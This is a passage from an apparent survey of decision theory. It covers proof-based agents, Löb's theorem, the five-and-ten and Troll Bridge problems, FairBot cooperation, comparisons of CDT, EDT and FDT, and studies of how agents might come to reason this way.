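The second obstacle is knowing how a change to one algorithm's node affects the others. A program that refers to the agent's algorithm should clearly change with it. The effect is much less clear for a program that merely tends to agree with hers, or for a person who relies on a rough idea of how she thinks. Experiments can often settle such questions about causes, but no experiment can make an algorithm return something other than what it returns. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that they need a better account of how changing one logical fact could affect another, which is what they were trying to formalize.

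### Searching for proofs

Their second attempt does without a graph. The environment is itself a program, which contains the agent and computes an outcome. If the agent has the code for both, it can look for a proof that a certain output leads to a certain outcome. Such a proof has to trace the effects of the agent's algorithm wherever it runs, so nobody needs to find the copies beforehand. Vladimir Slepnev described a precise model of this kind in 2011. Soares and Fallenstein's version works like this:

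```
for each outcome, from best to worst:
    for each available action:
        if Peano arithmetic proves "if I output this action,
        this outcome results":
            output the action and stop
if there is no such proof for any outcome:
    output the first action in alphabetical order
```

Peano arithmetic can prove statements about programs because one can encode programs as numbers. In the prisoner's dilemma between two copies, the agent first looks for a way to get a payoff of 3. Neither action leads to 3, since the copy always makes the same choice. The agent then looks for a way to get 2 and finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates.

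The algorithm needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether a proof exists, however long the search would take. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not write a practical program. More seriously, the algorithm can identify the best action only if there is a proof of what that action leads to. This causes problems if outcomes depend on chance, or if other agents are themselves searching for proofs about what the algorithm will do.

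### The five-and-ten problem

A search for proofs can go wrong even in a trivial choice. Suppose that a program can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and wants only to have as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, give the program this code:

```
search for a proof of a statement of the form
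    "if I take the $5 bill, I get x,
     and if I take the $10 bill, I get y"
if the search finds one in which x is greater than y:
    take the $5 bill
otherwise:
    take the $10 bill
```

Here *x* and *y* can each be $0, $5 or $10. The program also has the code of its environment, which pays it the value of the bill it takes. If it searches for proofs long enough, it always takes the $5 bill, although one would expect it to find no proof that the $5 bill is worth more, and so to take the $10 bill.

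The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. It says that if a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can prove P. Surprisingly, even a reliable system can therefore prove this conditional only for statements it can prove anyway, which excludes all false ones.

Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 bill, I get $5, and if I take the $10 bill, I get $0".

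1. Suppose that there is a proof of P.
2. The program will find it if it searches for long enough. Since $5 is more than $0, it will take the $5 bill.
3. The first half of P is then true, because the program gets $5.
4. The second half is true too. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, and the program doesn't take the $10 bill.
5. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true.

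Peano arithmetic can prove step 5. By Löb's theorem it can therefore prove P, so the program finds a proof of P and takes the $5 bill.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although it contains no logical mistake. The program turns down the $10 bill because it can prove that taking it would yield nothing, and it can prove this only because it turns the bill down. More computing time doesn't help, and because the program never takes the bill, it never observes what would happen.

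Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because their program takes the $5 bill when it finds a suitable proof and the $10 bill by default. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, describes a more even-handed agent that finds a proof about the value of each action and takes the action with the higher value. It can make the same mistake if it knows enough about the order in which it searches for proofs. For example, it might know that if there is a proof that the $10 bill yields $0, it will find that proof before any proof that the bill yields a different amount. Without such knowledge, the argument fails. If the argument worked regardless, the agent could prove both that it takes the $5 bill and that it takes the $10 bill, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

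Checking that a proof is valid isn't enough to protect an agent from choosing badly. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Fallenstein with first pointing out the problem, describes an agent that acts on a proof after confirming that it is valid. A malicious proof searcher can make this agent choose badly by giving it a valid but spurious proof.

### Playing chicken with the universe

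To fix this, Nesov proposed that before the agent looks at what its actions lead to, it should check whether it can prove that it won't take a particular action. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes that action. This is known as "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule.

If the agent's axioms prove only truths, it will never prove that it won't take the $10 bill, because it would respond to that proof by taking the bill. It therefore can't use that claim to prove that taking the bill would yield nothing, and is left with the genuine proof that taking it yields $10.

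Benson-Tilsen shows that searching in the right order has the same effect. If the agent can prove that it won't take an action, it can prove that the action has any value, and it records the first one it checks. If it first checks whether the $5 bill yields $5 and the $10 bill yields $0, it will take the $5 bill. Suppose instead that it starts from the highest possible value for both bills. A proof that it won't take the $10 bill would then lead it to record $10 for that bill and take it, since it breaks ties in favour of the $10 bill. This would be a contradiction, so there is no such proof, and the agent takes the $10 bill for the right reason.

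Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm also starts with the best outcome, so it avoids spurious proofs about itself. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for the simple agents he considers, starting with the best outcome is the only search strategy guaranteed to find the best action.

He isn't fully satisfied with this solution, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule.

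Another limitation is that the agent is protected only when it reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", in an environment where "High", "Med" and "Low" would yield 3, 2 and 1. One can prove that this program doesn't output "Med", and therefore also that if it did, the outcome would be 3. If their algorithm considers "Med" before "High", it concludes that "Med" is the program's best option. In their longer paper they ask what it means for such a program to choose something else, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

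### Programs that cooperate by proof

The main success of the proof approach also relies on Löb's theorem. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that play the game after reading each other's source code. An older solution was a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can exploit it, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that its cooperation is very fragile, since adding a comment to one copy's code would make the other defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever.

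Barasz and colleagues' alternative is a program called FairBot:

```
if Peano arithmetic proves "my opponent cooperates with me":
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Slepnev proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also seems consistent with their code.

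1. If there is a proof of A, then B is true, because the second FairBot cooperates when it can prove that the first one does.
2. Likewise, if there is a proof of B, then A is true.
3. Suppose that there is a proof of "A and B". Then there is a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. By steps 1 and 2, A and B are both true.
5. So if there is a proof of "A and B", then "A and B" is true.

Peano arithmetic can prove step 5, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. One can't use the same argument to show that they defect, because a FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect.

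The two programs can be written in different programming languages and even use different axioms, as long as the axioms have enough in common. They also don't need a halting oracle. A FairBot that checks only proofs up to a certain length will still cooperate with another if the limit is high enough, because there are versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have had 3. To fix this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

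For the second proof, PrudentBot needs a slightly stronger system that adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a constant defector because there is no proof that the defector cooperates. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that there is no such proof, because that would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed it can't do. Barasz and colleagues also looked for a sense in which a program of this kind could be optimal, but found several obstacles.

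The result makes precise the idea that agents who aren't copies can cooperate because they understand each other's reasoning. Barasz and colleagues say that provability provides "a genuine framework for counterfactual reasoning". But FairBot avoids the problem of logical counterfactuals without solving it. Its designers decided in advance when it should cooperate, and it never works out what would follow if it defected. An FDT agent has to compare its options, including those it won't take.

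### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent who isn't sure what her algorithm will return might seem to avoid the contradiction. She could give each output some probability, condition on each in turn, and choose the one with the highest expected utility. This requires a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and Soares and Fallenstein said no satisfactory one existed yet. Logical induction, a method that MIRI researchers published in 2016, assigns probabilities to such statements before they are proved or disproved, and improves them as it keeps calculating. An agent could use it to estimate a distant digit of pi or her own future output.

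But this doesn't tell her what would follow from an output she knows she won't give. Once she has worked out what she will do, her other options have probability zero, so she can't condition on them. EDT has the same problem with acts the agent is certain she won't perform. If she thinks an option is merely very unlikely, she can condition on it, but the result may be misleading, as it was for the follower of EDT in the cosmic ray problem.

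One remedy is a version of the chicken rule in which the agent takes any action she assigns zero probability. She could also take any action whose probability falls below some small threshold, or sometimes choose at random. Such experiments would let her see what each action leads to. But Benson-Tilsen notes that in one framework for logical probabilities, the first remedy might raise an action's probability only from zero to an infinitesimal.

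### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem that defeats agents who use these remedies. Abram Demski explains it in *Troll Bridge*. An agent can cross a bridge, which gets it 10, or take a route through the stream, which gets it 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic, a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will get −10.

In the first version, the agent takes whichever action it can prove has the highest utility, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent can reason like this:

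1. Suppose that I can prove that crossing leads to −10, and suppose that I cross anyway.
2. I cross only if I can prove that crossing leads to a good enough result, so I must also have proved that it leads to 0 or 10.
3. These proofs contradict each other, so arithmetic is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if I can prove that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10.

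By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, so it goes through the stream. An agent that insists on proof would understandably stay off the bridge, since it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. But Demski is worried by this agent's reason for staying off, which is that it is certain the bridge would blow up, as though it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing.

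In the second version, the agent uses probabilities, so it should be able to weigh the risk. It follows the chicken rule and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule, which applies when the agent has given crossing a probability of zero. If the agent thought there was a 1% chance of this, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8, far better than the stream.

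But the agent never makes this calculation. If it could prove that crossing leads to −10, it would cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem it can again prove that crossing leads to −10, so it doesn't cross. The size of the loss hardly matters, because even if an explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, the agent would be certain of that loss and would give up the chance of gaining 10.

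Random experiments don't help if the troll also counts them as a dumb reason. According to Demski, an agent that uses logical induction and occasionally experiments may cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop crossing. He states this result without including its proof. An agent that learns only from rewards can keep crossing if it starts out confident enough, because it never considers proofs like the one that stops the other agent.

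Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". In both problems the agent avoids an act because of what the act would reveal about the agent, which is a lesion in the smoking problem and faulty logic in Troll Bridge. He suggests that an agent that searches for proofs uses something like EDT, since it adds "I cross" to what it knows and works out what follows.

A reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane, since an agent that can cross only after proving its own consistency really would be inconsistent if it crossed. Demski replied that a chess player considering a strange move should work out where it leads before concluding that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise she might reject a good move as mad when it looks mad only because she never makes it. This convincingly explains what goes wrong, but it doesn't give a method for separating an act's consequences from what it reveals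 about the agent. Demski accepts that Troll Bridge may be too hard.

He doesn't expect such cases to be common, and uses this one to test theories of logical counterfactuals. The result is awkward because all his examples depend on some version of the chicken rule. The rule protects agents from spurious proofs, which he thinks are a much more common problem, but agents that use it can fall for the troll's argument.

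Eisenstat's problem was originally aimed at another proposal, which uses proof length to decide which logical consequences count. Under this proposal, an agent might trust a short proof of what an action leads to if it has no similarly short proof that it won't take the action. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a closely related case. Option 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and option 2 yields 5. The agent takes option 1 only if it can prove that doing so yields 10.

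If the agent took option 1, it could prove that it had done so and that this yields 10, and therefore that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's result, arithmetic would then be inconsistent and the agent would get 0. So "if I take option 1, I get 0" follows logically, but according to the post, we should trust our intuition that getting 0 is not a real consequence of taking option 1.

### Attempts in 2025 and 2026

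*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), which concerns agents that respond to one another's programs, uses Löb's theorem to show that two FairBots cooperate. It also treats the pair as an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by submitting a different program. A program that defected against FairBot would face defection in return and get 1 instead of 2. But like the 2014 result, this one doesn't require either program to work out what would follow from an output it won't give.

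The July 2026 proposal for a pragmatic FDT is meant to work without a general theory of logical counterfactuals. Because the agent considers only processes that match her own decision-making, she doesn't need to know how the rest of mathematics would change if her algorithm returned something else. But she still has to decide which processes to include in the supposition, and if one only partly matches her own reasoning, she faces the question that Soares and Fallenstein couldn't answer with their graphs.

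## How far the logical theories differ from causal and evidential theory

FDT agrees with CDT about the smoking lesion and with EDT about Newcomb's problem, but it disagrees with both about Parfit's hitchhiker. The table compares all five theories on the main problems discussed so far. Its EDT entries assume no ratification or tickle defence. A dagger (†) marks an entry that people dispute or that depends on details.

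| Problem | CDT | EDT | TDT | UDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain† | Smoke | Smoke† | Smoke |
| Cosmic ray | $100 | $1 or $100† | $100 | $100† | $100 |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Death in Damascus | Unstable† | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |
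| Death on Olympus | Go to a city | Climb | Climb | Climb | Climb |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuse | Refuse | Pay† | Pay | Pay |
| Transparent boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box† | One box | One box |
| Termite letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse† | Refuse | Refuse |
| Mechanical blackmail | Pay | Pay | Refuse† | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse† | Pay | Pay† |

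Most of the daggers under TDT mark results that depend on one reading of Yudkowsky's theory, in which an agent who supposes a different output also recalculates what she has seen. These are the results for the hitchhiker, the transparent boxes and the two blackmail problems. UDT has daggers because Dai left the task of distinguishing consequences from mere correlations to his "mathematical intuition". In counterfactual mugging, an agent who follows the printed FDT rule pays, because seeing heads only tells her which node to set, and tails keeps its probability of one half. Some people read FDT as closer to TDT, and on that reading she would refuse.

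### Four choices behind the table

A decision theory has to specify whether the agent compares her options by varying her act or the output of her decision function, and whether she does so by intervening or by conditioning. It also has to specify whether she first conditions on her observations, and whether she chooses a single act or a whole policy.

| Theory | What she varies | How | Conditions on observations first? | What she chooses |
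|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Her act | Intervenes | Yes | An act |
| EDT | Her act | Conditions | Yes | An act |
| TDT | Output of her computation | Intervenes | Yes† | An act |
| UDT (2009) | Output of her algorithm | Left open | No | An act |
| UDT1.1 | Output of her algorithm | Left open | No | A policy |
| FDT as printed | Output of her decision function | Intervenes | No | An act |
| Evidential FDT | Output of her decision function | Conditions | No | An act |
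| Updateless EDT | Her policy | Conditions | No | A policy |

These choices are mostly independent, so many combinations have no name. The main exception is that an agent who has ruled out every observation except her own usually has no reason to care which actions her policy assigns to the others.

Choosing a policy instead of an act seldom changes what the theory recommends, but it does in Dai's game, where two copies of an agent see different numbers and must give different answers. An FDT agent who chooses only her output for the number she sees faces the same tie as an agent following the original UDT. The version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer avoids the tie by choosing policies.

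### Turning CDT into FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT differs from CDT in two ways: which node the agent sets and how she responds to observations. Levinstein and Soares give a formula for FDT that has no term for observations, so it differs from CDT's only in the node. They call FDT "structurally very much like" CDT. In a footnote, they mention "a few more important differences" in the version they favour and refer readers to Dai.

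Making the two changes one at a time shows what each contributes:

| What she varies | What she has seen | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Termite letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her act | Held fixed (CDT) | Both boxes | Both boxes | Refuse |
| Her act | Not held fixed | Both boxes | Both boxes | Refuse |
| Her function's output | Held fixed | One box | Both boxes | Pay |
| Her function's output | Not held fixed (FDT) | One box | One box | Refuse |

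An agent who stops conditioning but still varies only her act behaves like a follower of CDT. Suppose she assigns probability *p* to the second transparent box being full. Deciding to take both boxes if she sees it full is worth *p* × $1,000 more than deciding to take one, because her act doesn't affect the forecast.

An agent who varies her function's output but holds fixed what she has seen takes one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem, but takes both when she can see the million. She also pays when she gets the termite letter. The letter is honest, so if it has arrived and her function outputs "pay", there can't be any termites. EDT makes the same mistake, while CDT avoids it. So someone persuaded by Newcomb's problem to intervene on her decision function also has a reason to change how she treats observations.

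### Conditioning instead of intervening

Yudkowsky and Soares allow for an evidential version of FDT, which some of the theory's supporters hope to develop:

Evidential FDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | FDT(P, x) = a)

This version would not need a graph. They don't adopt it because nobody has defined conditional probabilities that work when the condition is a false mathematical statement. Here the condition is that the function gives a particular output, which is false for every output except the one it actually gives.

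Even so, conditioning on an output is safer than conditioning on an act. In the cosmic ray problem, a ray makes the agent act against her function's output but doesn't change the output, so learning that her function outputs "take the $100" would not be evidence that a ray had struck her. She takes the $100 even if she had expected to take the $1, provided she gave the $100 output a probability above zero.

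An agent who follows updateless EDT still asks which option would be the best news, but her options are policies, and she judges them using the probabilities she had before she observed anything. She pays the driver and the mugger, takes one box whether or not she can see inside it, and refuses both blackmailers.

She may then still disagree with a follower of FDT in only two rows, the smoking lesion and the cosmic ray. In both cases she observes nothing relevant before choosing, so giving up updating makes no difference.

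The theories also disagree about the murder lesion problem. In the figures that Levinstein and Soares take from Joyce, 20% of people have the lesion, and 80% of them shoot, compared with 10% of everyone else. People who have the lesion and shoot make up 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the population, and people who shoot without having it make up 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%, so two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion and will miss.

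Shoot: 2/3 × (−30) + 1/3 × 10 = −16.7

Don't shoot: 0

A follower of updateless EDT does not shoot. On the graph that Levinstein and Soares draw, FDT recommends shooting, which has an expected value of 2.

These are weak grounds for preferring FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares want philosophers to abandon the smoking lesion problem. The cosmic ray problem traps only an agent who starts out expecting to choose badly, and the verdict on the murder lesion depends on how the graph is drawn. Levinstein and Soares's main case against EDT is the termite letter, but a follower of EDT can answer it by giving up updating, without mentioning decision functions. Levinstein and Soares also complain that EDT gets some problems right "for the wrong reason", since it treats every correlation alike. That may be true, but to persuade a follower of updateless EDT they need a convincing case in which treating every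 correlation alike leads her to the wrong act.

### Plans, binding and reflexive models

Several philosophers reached some of FDT's verdicts without supposing that separate systems share a computation. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), for example, David Gauthier held that an agent who had good reason to adopt a plan should carry it out as long as she can expect to do better than if she had never adopted it. The traveller should therefore pay her driver, because losing $1,000 is better than still being in the desert, where she would be if she had not planned to pay.

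Gauthier's test doesn't support paying in counterfactual mugging, because once the coin has landed heads, the agent would have been better off if she had never planned to pay. It also doesn't support refusing a blackmailer who has misjudged the agent, since without her plan to refuse she would have lost $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. FDT recommends sticking to the policy in both cases, because the agent also counts how the policy would have benefited her if the coin had landed tails or the blackmailer had judged her correctly.

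FDT and Gauthier's view also give different reasons for self-discipline. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who values getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a gym visit at $1,000. Getting fit takes a few dozen visits. A follower of CDT skips, because going today won't cause her to go next week. A follower of FDT goes, because next week's decision will be so much like today's that she should expect to make it the same way. On Gauthier's view, she goes because going is part of a plan that is still worth having. If a friend's wedding falls on a gym day, that decision may be too unlike the others for a follower of FDT to expect them to match, but the plan still covers it.

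Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) comes closer to UDT. It discusses a problem from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time at ever shorter intervals. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which is a loss of 10 to her. Accepting any one piece gains her a little, whatever she does about the others, so under both CDT and EDT she accepts them all and ends up with −9.

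Arntzenius and his co-authors defend standard decision theory by saying that Eve's trouble is her inability to bind herself. Meacham rejects this defence. In a footnote he sketches an alternative, cohesive decision theory, under which an agent does what she would have bound herself to do. Eve might take the first 20 pieces, which are worth 0.999999 together, and refuse the rest. (She has no best option, because one more piece would always be slightly better.)

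The agent would bind herself to a "comprehensive strategy", which gives an act for every decision problem she could face and so plays the same role as a policy in UDT. But the theory does not refer to algorithms, and one can rate these strategies by either causal or evidential expected utility. The evidential version is very close to updateless EDT. An agent who follows the causal version should still defect against a twin she has never been in contact with, since her choice of strategy has no effect on her twin's.

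Spohn, in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that followers of CDT should take one box without giving up CDT. The usual causal graph treats the act as something the agent sets from outside. Spohn's "reflexive" models add what causes the act, namely the decision situation, made up of her beliefs, desires and intentions. For Newcomb's problem, such a graph might look like this:

Act ← Decision situation → Prediction → Opaque box

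If the agent can settle her decision situation, for instance by forming a firm intention before the predictor examines her, she causes the million to be there in the ordinary sense of "cause". Spohn treats the toxin puzzle the same way. In that puzzle, a billionaire pays someone $1,000,000 if at midnight she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day, and she gets the money whether or not she drinks it, so once the afternoon comes she seems to have no reason to drink it.

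Spohn's graph is almost the same as FDT's, but its central node is a state of one particular person, so it can't explain why she should cooperate with a program on the far side of the universe that happens to reason as she does. His argument also seems to need an agent who can commit herself early. If the predictor examined her before she thought about the problem, it is hard to see how she can still cause the prediction. Levinstein and Soares call his theory a "very non-standard version" of CDT, and it is unclear how much of CDT it keeps.

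Computer scientist Ghislain Fourny's *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) assumes, as part of the game, that players would predict one another correctly whatever they chose. It then eliminates outcomes that no rational player would accept. Take a prisoner's dilemma that pays 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if only one defects. Defecting guarantees a player at least 1, so no rational player would accept 0. This eliminates both outcomes in which only one player defects. Cooperating now leads to 2 and defecting to 1, so both players cooperate. The method also works for games in which the players have different options and payoffs, as long as there are no ties, although sometimes no outcome survives. FDT would require some reason to think that the players' decisions depend on the same function before treating their choices as linked.

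### Honouring commitments

FDT's strangest verdicts can also be interpreted as the results of keeping commitments, rather than as part of a theory of choice. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT agree that someone who expects to meet a perfect blackmailer should bind herself in advance to refuse. She can't foresee every such case, but she could commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit herself to. From then on she behaves much as FDT recommends. When she pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, she can admit that paying does her no good and say that she is keeping her earlier commitment.

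This way, she doesn't have to claim that she can influence the past or that it is rational to let a blackmailer ruin her. Critics such as Schwarz and MacAskill could accept the advice about what to commit to and keep their own verdicts about the act.

But a follower of CDT would limit this commitment to predictions that nobody has made yet, since she thinks it can't affect earlier ones, while FDT covers those too. Plausibly, nobody has ever predicted a human being in enough detail for this difference to matter, but it could matter for a program whose original source code someone else already has, as in Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail.

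Meacham raises a further difficulty by distinguishing two senses of "binding". An agent may have an extra option that removes a later choice, or she may have the willpower to do what she planned. The general commitment relies on willpower. Meacham points out that willpower can't help an agent who always follows standard decision theory, because she would stop following the theory if she carried out a plan that violates it. Someone who keeps CDT as her theory of choice and FDT as her theory of commitment still has to decide which to act on when the driver asks for his money.

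The interpretation also covers only part of FDT, because commitment can replace FDT's treatment of observations but not its account of which systems depend on an agent's decision. An agent who faces a near-copy of herself has to know how the near-copy would have responded to a commitment before she can tell whether making it would have been good.

### Whether they form a separate class

Levinstein and Soares call FDT "a genuinely new theory" because its verdicts differ from both CDT's and EDT's. But verdicts are a poor way to tell theories apart, because an agent's acts also depend on her beliefs. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong 2017) gives the example of Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters toss a fair coin and wake her once if it lands heads or twice if it lands tails, using a drug to make her forget the first waking. Some philosophers think that when she wakes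 she should give tails a probability of 1/2, and others say 2/3.

Suppose that at each waking she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, and that she cares about her total winnings. If she follows CDT and gives tails a probability of 2/3, she will pay up to 67 cents. If she follows EDT and gives tails a probability of 1/2, she reasons that after tails she will buy two tickets, since she will choose the same way both times. At a price of *c*, she breaks even when:

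0.5 × 2 × (1 − c) = 0.5 × c

This also gives 67 cents. Nobody could tell from her bets which theory she follows.

Armstrong's own theory, which he describes as the anthropic version of UDT and FDT, avoids the dispute about probabilities by using only the coin's original odds. It links the decisions the agent makes at different wakings through beliefs that become true if the agent holds them. He says the theory resembles EDT more than CDT but has "distinct foundations".

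FDT is also more distinctive in its foundations. Followers of CDT or EDT can give up updating and choose whole policies without adopting a logical theory, as Meacham's proposal shows. They can't as easily adopt the practice of varying a function's output wherever anyone computes it. This practice is enough to make the logical theories a separate class, but nobody has a complete account of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the idea of an FDT agent controlling her function's output is less of a break with CDT than it looks. In a deterministic world, a CDT agent can perform only one act, yet she compares several. If it makes no sense for an FDT agent to "control" what her function returns, they say, it makes no sense for a CDT agent to control what her body does. The parallel holds for control, but the two agents suppose different kinds of thing. A CDT agent who will in fact turn right can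 suppose that she turns left, which would have been true if the past had been different. An FDT agent supposes that a function returns something it doesn't return, and no difference in the past could have made that true.

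## Whether agents come to reason this way by themselves

An agent could come to choose as the logical theories recommend without anyone persuading her that they are right. A machine that starts with CDT might rewrite its decision procedure. Competition might eliminate agents who choose differently, or training might reward choosing this way.

### Machines that rewrite themselves

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky argued that a machine following CDT or EDT would choose to imitate a TDT agent, if it could, on a large class of problems. In these problems, the payoff depends only on what the agent decides or would decide, not on how it reaches the decision.

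Suppose a machine follows CDT and knows that a Newcomb predictor will read its code tomorrow. If it installs a one-boxing procedure tonight, the predictor will very probably put the million in the opaque box, so CDT recommends this precommitment. For the same reason, the machine would install a procedure that pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker and cooperates with any copies people later make of it. It doesn't have to accept TDT to do this, since it only needs a procedure with the same outputs.

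This argument covers only predictions that nobody has made yet. If another predictor read the machine's code yesterday, the rewrite comes too late to affect what is in that predictor's box. Under CDT, the best new procedure therefore takes one box if the predictor read the code after the rewrite and both boxes if the predictor read it before. It also cooperates with copies made after the rewrite and defects against older ones. Anyone who kept the original code can still exploit the machine, as the researcher does in Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail.

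A machine that follows EDT has a later cutoff, as in counterfactual mugging. It would install a procedure that takes one box even if the predictor made its prediction yesterday, unless the machine had already seen what was in the box.

Some defenders of CDT, including Joyce, accept the split. Simon Burgess divides Newcomb's problem at the moment the predictor gathers its information. Before then, the agent should commit to taking one box if she can. If she hasn't committed by then, she should take both. On this view CDT does not contradict itself, because the agent's options have different effects at the two times.

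That position is consistent, but it doesn't help someone building a machine. If the machine can edit itself and expects to meet predictors, its designers can't assume it will keep using CDT or end up with TDT. It may end up with a procedure that treats two identical predictors differently because one read its code a day earlier than the other.

### An evolutionary simulation

Agents who can't rewrite themselves might still be replaced by agents who choose differently. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates populations in which FDT agents compete with CDT agents. In each generation the agents play 100 rounds of a game. The program then copies 1% of them, with a bias towards high scorers, and removes 1%, with a bias towards low scorers. It also gives 0.1% of them a random type, as a form of mutation.

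The first game is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7 each for mutual cooperation and 4 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, constant cooperators, and constant defectors, who represent followers of CDT. Before choosing, each player sees a signal of her opponent's type, which is correct 90% of the time and shows each of the other two types 5% of the time.

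An FDT agent who sees the signal "FDT" supposes that any other FDT agent who sees it will make the same choice. Since she defects on the other two signals, her expected payoffs work out as:

Cooperate: 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 7 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1) = 6.16

Defect: 0.05 × 4 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 4) = 4.30

So she cooperates. The average payoffs in the first generation are:

| | Against a defector | Against a cooperator | Against an FDT agent | Overall |
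|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Defector | 4 | 10 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1 | 7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

FDT agents came to dominate the population. They also did well when Topper drew the payoffs at random. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, they always defected, so they did no better than the defectors. An accuracy of about 65% was enough for them to dominate eventually.

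The result depends on the signal being honest. Topper's population has no agents who look like FDT agents but defect. With the payoffs above, such a mimic would get 4 from defectors, 10 from cooperators and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 from FDT agents, for an average of 7.8, which is higher than that of any type in the table. Topper argues that people can partly read one another's intentions, as poker players do, but that ability would have to be good enough to detect mimics too.

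The simulation's results also don't distinguish FDT from simpler ways of cooperating. An agent with the rule "cooperate with anyone who shows my signal" would get the same scores without reasoning about decision functions. A follower of EDT would too, because she would treat her own cooperation as evidence that similar agents cooperate. Topper left EDT out because of its problems and unpopularity.

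Another run started with about nine defectors for every FDT agent. FDT still took over, and Topper concludes that it can invade a population that follows CDT. But without mutation the ratio stayed at about nine to one. The FDT agents began cooperating with each other only once the two groups were roughly equal in size. Until then they defected too, so their numbers grew through random mutation rather than better choices.

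In the second game, each agent faces the transparent boxes alone, with $1,000 in one box and a possible $10,000 in the other. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an FDT agent averages 0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $9,910, while a CDT agent averages 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $11,000 = $1,100. FDT spread so fast that after 200 generations it made no difference whether the population had started entirely CDT. When Topper chose the payoffs and the accuracy at random, FDT quickly took over in three of six runs. These results show that FDT spreads where reliable predictors are common and reward agents who would take one box, but they don't show how common such predictors are.

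In the third game, each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two thirds of the average guess. One third of the players guess at random, one third follow CDT and one third follow FDT. Topper has the CDT agents ignore one another, so they guess 23.68. The FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right. But a CDT agent can predict what other CDT agents will guess while believing that she has no influence on them. If the CDT agents did this, both groups would guess 20 and neither would have an advantage. Topper concedes that the CDT agents in this game are "rather shallow".

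### Where reinforcement learners settle

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out acts and receives rewards. A common type of learner estimates how much reward each act brings, usually picks the act with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries the others. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens to such learners when the rewards also depend on their policy, which here means the probability that they choose each act.

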